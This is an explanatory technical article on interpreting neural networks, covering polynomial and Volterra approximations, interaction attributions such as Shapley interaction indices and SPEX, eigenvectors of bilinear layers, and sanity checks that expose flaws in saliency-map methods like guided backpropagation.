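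They first tested this on 500 noisy samples of $4x_1 - 3x_2x_3$, using networks with three hidden layers of 100 tanh units. A third-order polynomial closely matched the constrained network's predictions, and its two largest coefficients, averaged over ten training runs, were those of $x_1$ and $x_2x_3$. The polynomial for an unconstrained network trained on the same data didn't match that network's predictions, because many sums were too far from zero. The constraint slowed training.

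On a larger dataset, the task was to classify patches of forest into seven types from 54 variables, such as elevation. Morala and colleagues measured how often each polynomial chose the same type as the network:

| Highest order | Terms per forest type | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 99.34% |
| 2 | 1,540 | 99.34% |
| 3 | 29,260 | 95.31% |

Morala and colleagues take this as evidence that the method can represent a network accurately. But a formula with 55 terms is a linear model, so the network must have learned almost linear scores. If they used the weight constraint here too, it may be partly responsible, because it keeps the sums where tanh is nearly linear. In the earlier experiment, it made the sums even smaller in deeper layers. The network's accuracy was only 71.7%, so a less restricted network might have learned something that a linear model couldn't reproduce.

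The third-order result also shows that a longer series can be worse. Morala and colleagues attribute the drop to Taylor expansions, which are accurate over a wider range when they have more terms, but their error grows faster outside it. A Wiener series can't get worse in this way on the input distribution it was built for, because each extra term reduces the mean squared error or leaves it unchanged.

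### Fitting over a distribution in closed form

Belrose and Rigg take this approach for networks with one hidden layer. They look for the polynomial with the smallest mean squared error over a Gaussian input distribution, rather than expanding each unit around a point. They can calculate the necessary averages exactly, without the usual sampling, because the weighted sum entering each hidden unit is Gaussian when the inputs are. The linear coefficients then follow from Stein's lemma.

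For the quadratic coefficients, one needs averages like $\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)\,x_ix_j]$, where $z$ is the sum entering a unit. Belrose and Rigg reduce these to averages over $z$ alone. They write each input as its best linear prediction from $z$ plus a remainder, $x_i = \alpha_i + \beta_iz + \varepsilon_i$, where the remainder is independent of $z$. Multiplying out gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)\,x_ix_j] = \beta_i\beta_j\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)z^2] + (\alpha_i\beta_j + \alpha_j\beta_i)\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)z] + \big(\alpha_i\alpha_j + \operatorname{cov}(\varepsilon_i,\varepsilon_j)\big)\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)]$$

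The last term of the paper's formula multiplies $\alpha_i\alpha_j$ by the covariance instead of adding it, which must be a misprint. For $g$ with unit Gaussian inputs, the average of $g\,x_1x_2$ is 0.062, but the printed formula gives 0.245. The method extends to the gated units of many language models, because the two weighted sums in such a unit are jointly Gaussian.

Belrose and Rigg tested the approach on a ReLU network trained on MNIST. Their input distribution was a mixture of ten Gaussians, one per digit, with the same means and covariances as the real images. The quadratic polynomial explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. The closed-form calculation for the mixture was too large, so they found this polynomial by starting from the solution for a single standard Gaussian, for which the covariance matrix is diagonal, and adjusting the coefficients by gradient descent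 on samples from the mixture.

They also fitted polynomials at many points during training. Between about 500 and 4,000 training steps, the share of variance missed by the linear fit rose sharply, while the share missed by the quadratic fit barely changed. This suggests that the network first learned mainly linear features and then added largely quadratic ones.

To test whether the fits describe what the network uses, Belrose and Rigg took the linear coefficients for all ten digits and found the ten directions in image space to which the linear model responds. They then removed these directions from the test images. Removing the strongest four reduced the network's accuracy to below 50%, and removing all ten reduced it to roughly chance level, although a person could still read the digits. The network therefore depends heavily on these ten directions out of 784. However, the digits may also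 differ a great deal along these directions, in which case removing them would harm many other classifiers too.

This is a much better result than the phoneme network's 43.7%, but the two aren't directly comparable. Explaining variance is a different goal from classifying correctly, MNIST is an easy dataset, and Belrose and Rigg fitted the polynomial to the network's outputs over a realistic distribution of inputs. They also say that if the best quadratic fits a network poorly, their approach alone can do little to interpret that network.

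### Networks built from Volterra filters

Another option is to build the network out of polynomials, so that no approximation is necessary. A simple example is the bilinear layer, which multiplies two weighted sums, like a gated unit without the nonlinear function. Each output is exactly a second-order Volterra series. Belrose and Rigg report that bilinear layers perform about as well as the usual gated ones.

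Volterra neural networks replace the weighted sums of a convolutional network with Volterra filters of second or third order. The main obstacle is again the number of coefficients. A filter over a 3 by 3 patch with 64 channels has 576 inputs, so a full third-order kernel has about 32 million coefficients.

Yun, Krim and Bao (2026), in *Learning with Volterra Neural Networks*, reduce this number by writing each order as a sum of powers of weighted sums:

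$$f(x) = \sum_{r=1}^{p}\sum_{m=1}^{M_r} \gamma_{r,m}\,(w_{r,m}\cdot x)^r$$

Here $p$ is the highest order, $M_r$ is the number of terms of order $r$, and training determines every $\gamma$ and $w$. For the patch above, a term of any order needs only 577 numbers. The formula has the same structure as the kernels of a network with one hidden layer, since each term acts as a hidden unit that raises its weighted sum to a power. Using few terms saves parameters, but the formula then can't represent every possible kernel.

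Yun and colleagues compared this design with an earlier Volterra network on UCF101, a collection of videos of human actions, using the same overall architecture and training procedure:

| Network | Highest order | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Volterra network, small | – | 12.4 million | 86.16% |
| New design, small | 2 | 7.7 million | 86.51% |
| New design, small | 3 | 12.2 million | 90.02% |
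| Earlier Volterra network, large | – | 27.1 million | 90.28% |
| New design, large | 2 | 17.8 million | 91.17% |
| New design, large | 3 | 29.1 million | 92.67% |

The small second-order version matched the earlier network with 38% fewer parameters. The design can also replace ordinary convolutions. In DnCNN, a standard image denoiser, it cut parameters by a third and slightly improved the results. In an image classifier for the ImageNet dataset, it raised accuracy from 81.3% to 81.6%.

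These experiments measure accuracy and efficiency, not whether the networks are easier to understand. Within one layer, the linear, quadratic and cubic parts are separate, so a researcher can examine each on its own. But the orders multiply from layer to layer. Ten stacked third-order layers form a polynomial of order $3^{10}$, or 59,049, whose kernels are too large for anyone to write out or read.

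## Interactions: what a local linear map misses and a series keeps

A Volterra series needs so many coefficients because it includes products of inputs, and the products describe interactions. Two inputs interact when the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. The simplest measure of this is the mixed difference. For the toy network $g$ on the unit square it is

$$g(1,1) - g(1,0) - g(0,1) + g(0,0) = 1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$$

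This is the first input's effect when the second is on (0) minus its effect when the second is off (1). A negative value means the inputs are partly redundant. For a logical AND, where neither input has an effect alone, the value is +1.

The mixed difference of a linear map $b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is always zero because every coefficient cancels, so no choice of neighbourhood or fitting method can make it nonzero. Adding one product term is enough here, since $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ equals $g$ at all four corners.

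### One network, two signs

The coefficient of $x_1x_2$ depends on which inputs are considered. In the Wiener series of $g$ for independent Gaussian inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, it is about +0.06 (0.031 for each order of the two inputs), while at the corners it is −1.

The upward bend of $g$ along the line $x_1 + x_2 = 0$ makes the inputs reinforce each other, and the downward bend along the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ makes them redundant. A mixed difference over the unit square adds up the bends inside the square. Only the downward bend contributes, because its line cuts the square in half while the line of the upward bend only touches a corner. The Gaussian covers both lines and puts slightly more weight on the upward bend.

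Moving the square has the same effect. If each input steps from −0.5 to 0.5 instead of from 0 to 1, then $g$ is 1 only when both inputs are 0.5, so it computes an AND, with a mixed difference of +1. Moving the Gaussian also changes the coefficient, which is zero for inputs centred on (0.25, 0.25) and −0.12 for inputs centred on (1, 1).

A Wiener series covers all inputs, but its interaction coefficient averages local interactions that may have opposite signs. Interpreting +0.06 as weak reinforcement between the inputs would be badly wrong at the four corners.

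### Local maps and series, point by point

The table compares a local linear map with a series that stops at second order, or at third order in the row on thresholds. The series are Wiener series for unit Gaussian inputs around the origin unless otherwise noted.

| | Local linear map | Truncated series | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint effects | Omits them | Keeps them up to its order | For $x_1x_2$, the tangent at (1, 1) gives −1 at (0, 0). The series gives the correct 0. |
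| Saturation | The tangent is flat and misses larger changes | Captures larger changes roughly but blurs the flat part | From (1, 1) to (0, 0), $g$ changes by −1. The tangent gives 0 and the series −0.65. |
| Sharp thresholds | Can be exact on one side, but ignores the other | Smooths the jump | A step from 0 to 1 at $x = 0$. The series gives 0.44 at −0.1 and 0.56 at 0.1. |
| Dependence on context | Needs a new map for each context | One formula for how the slopes vary | In $x_1x_2$, the slope for $x_1$ is 1 at (1, 1) and −1 at (1, −1). The series gives it as $x_2$. |
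| Prediction far away | Good as long as the slopes hold | Good where the distribution has weight | At (3, 3), $g$ is 1. The linear piece from (1, 1) gives 1 and the series 2.99. |
| Number of coefficients | One per input, plus a constant | About half the square of the number of inputs | For 1,280 inputs, 1,281 against 821,121. |
| Input distribution | Irrelevant to a derivative, but matters to a fitted line | Determines the Wiener coefficients | The $x_1x_2$ coefficient of $g$ is +0.06 around the origin and −0.12 around (1, 1). |

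A low-order series approximates a network well where slopes change gradually and poorly at thresholds. Every ReLU unit has a threshold, so the series is better suited to networks with smooth or multiplicative units than to ReLU networks.

### Could a second-order kernel have described the auditory cortex?

The 1,280 inputs in the table are the sound grid that Keshishian and colleagues used. The linear maps of their ReLU networks varied from moment to moment in gain, delay and shape. In a second-order model, the slopes are $h + 2Hx$, where $x$ is the sound, $h$ holds the first-order coefficients and $H$ holds the second-order ones. Its maps can also vary, but only linearly with the sound.

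First- and second-order terms are enough to produce gain changes, shape changes and temporal hold. In the product $(1 + c\cdot x)(w\cdot x)$, which has only terms of these orders, the sum $c\cdot x$ turns the gain of the filter $w$ up or down. The filter's shape can change if the weight for one frequency depends on the energy at another. Squaring the output of a brief filter and adding up the squares over the last 150 milliseconds can produce temporal hold. After a single burst of sound, the slopes form a copy of the brief filter at the burst's delay, and this copy moves back in time as the burst recedes.

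A second-order kernel couldn't have represented a gain that levels off for loud sounds, a weight that appears only above a threshold, or a change that requires two other sounds together. It would also have been hard to estimate, because thirty minutes of speech in 10-millisecond steps gives only 180,000 time points for fitting 819,840 second-order coefficients. The fit would have needed strong constraints.

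### How single-input scores divide an interaction

Attribution methods give one score per input, so they have to assign the effects of interactions to individual inputs. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) work out how they do this in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*. They expand the output in a Taylor series around a baseline and group the terms by the inputs that appear in them. Terms with a single input make up that input's independent effect, and terms that contain exactly the inputs in a set $S$ make up the interaction effect of $S$.

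They prove that this interaction effect equals the Harsanyi dividend, a quantity from game theory:

$$H(S) = \sum_{T\subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|} f(x_T)$$

Here $x_T$ is the input with everything outside $T$ set to the baseline. For a pair, $H$ is the mixed difference. Computing $H$ doesn't require the Taylor series, only four runs of the network for a pair and $2^k$ runs for a set of $k$ inputs.

Their example is a classifier that recognises a study room by the score $3x_{\text{book}} + 2x_{\text{desk}}x_{\text{lamp}}x_{\text{book}}$, which is 5 when all three objects are present. An input's Shapley value is the change in the score when that input is added, averaged over all orders of adding the inputs. Shapley values divide the interaction equally among the three objects, so the book gets 3.67 and the desk and lamp get 0.67 each. Deleting one object at a time credits each object with the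 whole interaction, so the book gets 5 and the desk and lamp get 2 each, a total of 9. Integrated gradients divides a product in proportion to the powers of its inputs, so $x_1$ receives two thirds of $x_1^2x_2$.

Deng and colleagues call a division faithful if each input gets all of its own independent effect, interactions are divided only among the inputs involved, and nothing is lost or counted twice. Shapley values and integrated gradients satisfy all three conditions. But even a faithful division doesn't show how the inputs interact. At (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), both methods give each input 0.5 for $g$, for the AND function $x_1x_2$, and for the average $(x_1 + x_2)/2$. Resetting one input to 0 leaves the output at 1 for $g$ but lowers it to 0 for the AND and 0.5 for the average.

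Gradient times input can include interactions, contrary to their conclusion that it keeps only a first-order term. Their series uses derivatives at the baseline, while the method uses the gradient at the input. For $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), the first-order terms are 1 each, but gradient times input gives 0 each because the interaction contributes −1 to each partial derivative there.

Interactions also depend on how an input's absence is defined. Sarpong and Commey distinguish two common definitions. One replaces the absent inputs with reference values, and the other averages the output over data that match the inputs still present. These agree in general only if the inputs are independent. Suppose the two inputs of an AND are always equal in the data, half the time 0 and half the time 1. With a reference of zero, the interaction at (1, 1) is +1. Under the second definition, if one input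 is 1, the other must be too, so the output is 1 with either input present and 0.5 with neither. The interaction is then $1 - 1 - 1 + 0.5 = -0.5$.

### Integrated Hessians

A natural way to score pairs is to use second derivatives. The plain Hessian at the input has the weakness of the plain gradient, since it is close to zero wherever the function is saturated. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, instead apply integrated gradients twice. The first application gives each input a score, and the second explains how much input $j$ contributed to the score of input $i$. For two different inputs the result is

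$$\Gamma_{ij}(x) = (x_i - x_i')(x_j - x_j')\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\big(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

An input's score with itself, $\Gamma_{ii}$, is its integrated-gradients score minus the sum of its interactions with the other inputs. All the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$.

Second derivatives miss the interactions in a ReLU network because those interactions all occur at the kinks. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with the softplus function $\frac1c\log(1 + e^{cx})$, which rounds off the kink and approaches the ReLU as $c$ grows. (They print a minus sign in the exponent, which must be a misprint, since that function falls as $x$ rises.) The network needs no retraining. But a closer approximation takes more computation, because their bound on the number of points for the integral, proved for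 a one-layer network, grows with $c^2$.

For $g$ at (1, 1), the score for the pair approaches −0.17 as $c$ grows. The pair appears twice, as $\Gamma_{12}$ and $\Gamma_{21}$, so its total is −0.35, much smaller in magnitude than the mixed difference of −1. The self-scores include part of the interaction, even for $x_1x_2$, where all four scores are 0.25. Janizek and colleagues describe $\Gamma_{ii}$ as the main effect that remains after subtracting interactions, but in $x_1x_2$ neither input has any effect alone. The signs of the pair scores are easier to interpret than their sizes.

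The sign of an interaction can be informative. Given the sentence "this movie was not bad", the language model DistilBERT predicted a positive review with 98.2% confidence, and a simpler convolutional network predicted a negative one with 97.6%. DistilBERT had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad", while the simpler network had mostly negative interactions, such as between "movie" and "bad". In other reviews, several negative adjectives about the same noun interacted positively with one another because of saturation, where each additional adjective has less effect.

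In a test with known interactions, Janizek and colleagues trained a network on sums of 20 pairwise functions of ten inputs. They then removed the interactions that each method ranked highest, retrained the network, and measured how quickly its error grew. They write in the text that Integrated Hessians beat every other method, but in a figure caption they make an exception for an estimate of the Shapley interaction index. But computing that estimate for 1,000 examples with 500 inputs each would have taken about 1,000 hours.

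### Shapley interaction indices

The Shapley interaction index of a pair is its mixed difference averaged over all the combinations of other inputs that could be present, with weights that depend on how many are present. Several related indices differ in how they treat interactions among larger sets. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, collect their formulas, which give the following scores for the function $x_1x_2x_3$ at (1, 1, 1) if one stops at pairs:

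| Index | Each single input | Each pair | Total, with any constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | −1/4 | 1/2 | 0.875 |

The function consists of one three-way interaction, which an explanation limited to pairs cannot represent. Shapley–Taylor divides it among the pairs. Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf fit the best second-order polynomial under different weightings of the masks, which makes the scores of single inputs negative although no input ever lowers the output. Faith-Banzhaf weights all masks equally, so it is the counterpart of a truncated Wiener series for inputs that are either on or off. With only two inputs, there are no higher-order interactions to divide, and all four indices give the mixed difference.

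These indices consider every pair, or every larger set up to the chosen order, and the established software handles only about 20 inputs.

### Searching for interactions in language models

SPEX, the method that Kang and colleagues propose, avoids listing all the sets. It assumes that only a few interactions matter and searches for those. The starting point is that any function of on/off masks is a sum over sets of inputs,

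$$f(m) = \sum_T (-1)^{|T\cap m|}\,F(T)$$

where $m$ is the set of inputs that are on. The coefficients $F(T)$ form the function's Fourier transform. For $g$, they are 0.75 for the empty set and −0.25 for each of the other three sets.

SPEX runs the model on a family of 256 masks, chosen so that the Fourier transform of the outputs gives 256 sums of coefficients. If few coefficients are large, most of these sums contain at most one large coefficient. To identify the set $T$ that a large coefficient $F(T)$ belongs to, SPEX shifts all the masks in a known way, which flips the sign of $F(T)$ or leaves it unchanged, depending on $T$. After enough shifts, the pattern of signs identifies the set. An error-correcting code of the kind used in digital communications lets SPEX identify the set despite noise from the many small coefficients. SPEX then subtracts the coefficients it has found and repeats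 the search.

Kang and colleagues measured how well different explanations predict the output for random masks, in tasks where a language model judges film reviews or answers questions. The table gives their $R^2$, with least-squares fits in the first two columns of results:

| Task and input size | Single inputs | With pairs | SPEX | Terms in SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 370 |
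| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 150 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | – | 0.71 | 82 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 108 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 79 |

For the reviews of up to 63 words, interactions between pairs of words account for most of what a linear explanation misses. Pairs are not enough for the short inputs from HotpotQA, a dataset with questions that require combining facts from several articles. There, fourth-order interactions raised the $R^2$ from 0.63 to 0.84. SPEX needs far fewer terms than a full quadratic model, which has 1,953 pair terms for a 63-word review.

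The result in the top row is less impressive than it looks. SPEX runs the model at least 16,128 times, but 11 words allow only 2,048 different masks, so one could try them all. With random masks, a high $R^2$ also means that the explanation fits the model's behaviour on text with about half its words missing.

A better test is whether an explanation predicts the effect of a meaningful change. Kang and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 3B a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered correctly 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in an irrelevant final sentence about not having stretched, and found a strong interaction among the words "you haven't yet". Deleting the sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%. That supports the explanation, although most of the errors remained.

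*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of runs about tenfold by using a pattern in the interactions. When three words interact strongly, pairs of them tend to as well. In 20 examples from each of two tasks, removing one member from a top interaction left another top interaction over 80% of the time. Boosted decision trees learn such patterns well, since each split builds on earlier ones. ProxySPEX therefore fits trees to the model's outputs on random masks, calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly, and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the trees' accuracy in two tasks.

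The shortcut can fail when a function has an interaction but no smaller terms among the same inputs. The exclusive OR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on, has a coefficient for the pair but none for either input alone, so a tree's first split does not improve its fit. Butler and colleagues confirm in simulations that the trees do worse on functions without the hierarchy.

### How many terms a person can use

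A linear map with ten inputs has ten coefficients besides its constant, and pairwise interactions add 45 more. Interactions also make the single-input coefficients harder to interpret, because they depend on the reference point. In $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$, the coefficient of $x_1$ is its effect only when $x_2$ is zero. Written in terms of displacements $d_1$ and $d_2$ from $(1, 1)$, the same function is $1 - d_1d_2$, which has no single-input terms. In a linear map, changing the reference point changes only the constant.

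A long formula may also describe a simple rule. "At least one of these ten words is present" is easy to understand, but it has 1,023 terms when written as a sum of products. The number of terms therefore depends on the formula's building blocks as well as on the model.

There is little evidence on how many interactions people can use. Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments with students and crowd workers used scores for single features. Kang and colleagues say that going through interactions by hand can be slow, and Butler and colleagues concede that interactions are harder to parse than single scores. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) adds that comparing SPEX with human annotations doesn't answer the question, because the annotators marked a flat list of relevant text and not how its parts combine. Overlap with such a list shows that SPEX found the right passages, but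 not whether a reader could make sense of the interactions.

### Bilinear layers and their eigenvectors

Linear algebra offers a way to regroup the terms of a quadratic. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, apply it to bilinear layers, whose hidden units compute products $(w\cdot x)(v\cdot x)$, so the coefficients come straight from the weights. Any chosen output of the layer is then $x^{T}Qx$, where $Q$ is a symmetric matrix of pair coefficients. Such a matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors $v_k$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_k$, and

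$$x^{T}Qx = \sum_k \lambda_k\,(v_k\cdot x)^2$$

The products of different inputs have disappeared, and what remains is a sum of squares that one can read separately. For example,

$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2$$

For an image classifier, each eigenvector is a picture, and its eigenvalue determines how strongly a match counts for or against a category. Pearce and colleagues found that a handful of eigenvectors per digit kept accuracy on handwritten digits within about 0.01% of the full model's. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, and the next two respond to the lower part. The strongest eigenvectors were also similar across training runs, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9. Because the match is squared, though, an eigenvector responds equally to a pattern and its negative.

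In another test, they trained a bilinear network to detect whether an image resembled either a particular handwritten 1 or its negative. One eigenvector dominated, and it showed the target. The task suits the method unusually well because detecting both an image and its negative requires just a square.

The results for language models are weaker. Pearce and colleagues studied features from sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many directions, only a few of them active at once. In a six-layer model trained on children's stories, one feature responds to phrases like "not good". Its weights show something like an AND, because words of negation and words of negative sentiment interact strongly with each other but hardly with themselves. Two eigenvectors predicted the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66 overall and 0.76 when the feature was active. They say they cherry-picked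 this example. Across many features in three models, two eigenvectors usually gave a correlation above 0.75 when the feature was active, though 0.75 still leaves 44% of the variance unexplained.

The description is exact only within a layer, and it requires a meaningful output to explain. In a deep model, that means features learned from data. Eigenvectors also have to be perpendicular, but the patterns a network uses may not be. If a layer computes $(p\cdot x)^2 + (q\cdot x)^2$ for two overlapping patterns $p$ and $q$ of equal length, its eigenvectors point along $p + q$ and $p - q$ rather than along $p$ and $q$.

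## Explanations that ignore the model or change between near-identical inputs

An explanation of a network should depend on the network, and two inputs that look the same and get the same prediction should usually get similar explanations. Researchers have found that popular methods fail one or the other of these requirements. Most of their experiments used image classifiers, where an explanation is a picture, and a person can easily mistake a plausible picture for a correct explanation.

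### Randomising the weights and the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They computed a map for an image using a trained network, replaced the network's weights with random numbers, and computed the map again. A network with random weights can't recognise anything, so a map that barely changes contains little information about the training.

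In the main version of the test, they started at the output and randomised one more layer, or block of layers, at each step. For Inception v3, a standard classifier of photographs, this took 17 steps. They also tried randomising a single layer and leaving the others intact.

In another test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. It got over 95% of the training images right but did no better than chance on new ones. If its maps match those of a network trained on the real labels, the maps can't be showing how images relate to their categories.

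They also tested guided backpropagation and GradCAM. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass. GradCAM adds up the activation maps of the last convolutional layer, weighting each by its average gradient, and keeps the positive part as a coarse heat map.

| Method | Maps after randomising the weights | Maps after training on shuffled labels |
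|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Change substantially | Change substantially |
| GradCAM | Change substantially | Become more fragmented |
| Guided backpropagation | Barely change | Change, but still highlight most of the digit |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Look similar, but the signs scramble | Signs change, but the digit stays visible |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the gradient and GradCAM pass their randomization tests, while guided backpropagation and its product with GradCAM fail. Gradient times input and integrated gradients are harder to classify. In Inception v3, their maps still showed the outline of a bird after the weights in several blocks were randomized. But the rank correlation between the original and new signed maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

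The outline remains visible because these methods multiply something by the input. Suppose 80% of an image's pixels are black, with a value of zero, and the rest are equally bright. Multiplying the image by two unrelated sets of random slopes and taking absolute values gives two products with a rank correlation of 0.98, because their zeros are in the same places. With the signs included, the correlation is zero. Taking absolute values, which is common in saliency maps, can therefore make a method look insensitive to the network when it isn't.

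Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained network. The guided backpropagation maps looked strikingly similar to that output. Even an accurate gradient can resemble the output of an edge detector. In a network that applies one small filter across an image, passes the results through ReLUs and adds them up, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are on. The pattern of active ReLUs is constant in uniform areas and changes at edges.

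### How guided backpropagation copies the image

Guided backpropagation produces much cleaner pictures than the gradient does. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) shows that these pictures are partial copies of the input.

Their argument starts with a network that has one convolutional layer and random weights. Let $y$ be a small patch of the image, $w_i$ the weights of filter $i$, and $V_i$ the weight that connects the filter's output for this patch to a category score. Guided backpropagation gives the patch the scores

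$$\sum_i \max(V_i, 0)\;\mathbf{1}[w_i\cdot y > 0]\;w_i$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the filter is on and 0 otherwise. This sum resembles $y$ for three reasons:

1. Every filter that is on has $w_i\cdot y > 0$, so it points at least slightly in the direction of $y$.
2. No coefficient is negative, so nothing cancels this shared direction.
3. In all other directions, the random filters average out.

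The patches together then form a picture of the input, whichever category score one explains. The plain gradient keeps the negative values of $V_i$, so the filters cancel and the map is noise, which is the right answer for a random network. (The copy isn't exact. With Gaussian weights the sum is proportional to $y/\lVert y\rVert$, so faint patches come out as strongly as bright ones.)

Small patches make the copying easy because the averaging then needs fewer filters. In an experiment with random weights, 256 filters produced a recognisable picture of a cat, while a network with 4,096 hidden units, each connected to the whole image, produced noise.

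Training makes the copy more selective, because trained filters respond mainly to edges and other particular patterns, and patches without these patterns disappear from the map. But in VGG-16, an image classifier, the guided backpropagation map hardly depended on whether the final, fully connected layers had trained or random weights. Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a "busby", a fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

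The toy network $g$ has the same problem at (1, 1), where both of its hidden units are on. Guided backpropagation discards the path through the second unit, which has a negative weight, and gives both inputs a score of 1. For the network $-g$, it discards the other path and again gives both inputs a score of 1. If raising an input raised $g$, it would have to lower $-g$, so these scores can't be right for both networks. (The true gradient is zero in both cases.)

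### Rules that lose the last layers

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a different mechanism in several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. One common rule passes a unit's score back only to the inputs that contributed positively to it, in proportion to their contributions. For each layer, this amounts to multiplying by a matrix that has no negative entries and whose columns each add up to 1. Suppose a network has two outputs and four layers, and every layer has the same matrix:

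$$\begin{pmatrix}0.7 & 0.4\\ 0.3 & 0.6\end{pmatrix}^4 = \begin{pmatrix}0.575 & 0.567\\ 0.425 & 0.433\end{pmatrix}$$

The left and right columns of the result are the maps for the first and second outputs. They are almost identical because each multiplication replaces the columns with weighted averages of those columns. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the columns of a long product of non-negative matrices always become multiples of one another. The last layers can then change only the scale of the map, which the usual normalisation removes. The matrices in an ordinary gradient have entries of both signs, which prevents this.

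They confirmed the effect on 200 images per network by comparing the map for the correct category with the map for a random category. They measured similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The SSIM was very close to 1 for the affected methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. In one example, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically the same.

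DeepLIFT was the only modified backpropagation rule that passed when Sixt and colleagues tested them. It tracks positive and negative contributions separately and lets each influence the other. When the researchers removed this interaction, DeepLIFT failed too. The simplest version of layer-wise relevance propagation also avoids the problem, since it keeps all the signs and gives the same result as gradient times input in many ReLU networks.

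They also found a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code that kept the guided backpropagation maps identical when the early layers changed. The maps depend on the early layers, as Nie and colleagues' analysis predicts, so "barely change" in the table above is too strong. But they are still insensitive to the last layers, which use an image's features to choose a category.

### Objections to the randomisation test

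Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the results of sanity checks depend on the task. Most images in the standard datasets have a single object in the middle, and a correct map would highlight it. A random network may also respond most strongly there, so its map could look like the trained network's even if the method describes both networks correctly.

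They therefore designed tasks for which they knew the correct map. In one, each input combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the espresso. They fine-tuned a network pretrained on ordinary photographs on this task. The gradient and guided backpropagation maps highlighted both photographs for the random network and the original pretrained network, but only the espresso for the fine-tuned network. The evidence consists of example maps judged by eye, but a map that highlights the wrong photograph is easy to spot.

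This result is compatible with Nie and colleagues' analysis. The further training could change the convolutional layers so that they filtered out the irrelevant photograph, and guided backpropagation depends on those layers. Guided backpropagation can therefore show what a network has learned to filter out, but not why the network scores "cat" above "dog" when the image contains features of both.

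Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, several of whom had helped to develop layer-wise relevance propagation, object to the measurement. For two maps $A$ and $B$, SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the maps within a small area, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. If both maps are pure noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the factor. A method that returned random numbers would therefore pass with an excellent score. Gradients of deep networks are noisy, so part of their good result may come from the noise.

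They also object to randomising the top layers first. While the early layers are intact, a feature they filter out still can't affect the output, so a faithful map should still give it a score of zero. In their example with VGG-16, the surface of a lake stayed irrelevant when they randomised all the layers above the twelfth. Skip connections preserve even more of the network's original behaviour. When they randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, which has many such connections, the network's scores for the 1,000 categories were still clearly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful explanation shouldn't change completely either.

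A small result in another paper supports this point. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* reports rank correlations between maps before and after randomising a network's last layer:

| Method | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.49 |
| Gradient | 0.30 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.30 |
| SHAP (an estimate of Shapley values) | 0.11 |

Leave-one-out has the highest correlation in this 2020 comparison, but it depends on the network, because it removes each feature and runs the network again. A correlation of 0.49 therefore doesn't show that a method is insensitive to the weights.

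Binder and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation beat the gradient methods in tests that blur the highest-scoring parts of an image and measure the effect on the output. This need not contradict the evidence against these methods, because blurring the only object in an image will harm almost any prediction, so a map can do well by highlighting the object without distinguishing between categories. There is also evidence against guided backpropagation besides the randomisation test. Its maps are nearly identical for different categories, which noise can't explain, and Nie and colleagues derive the copying from the method's rule.

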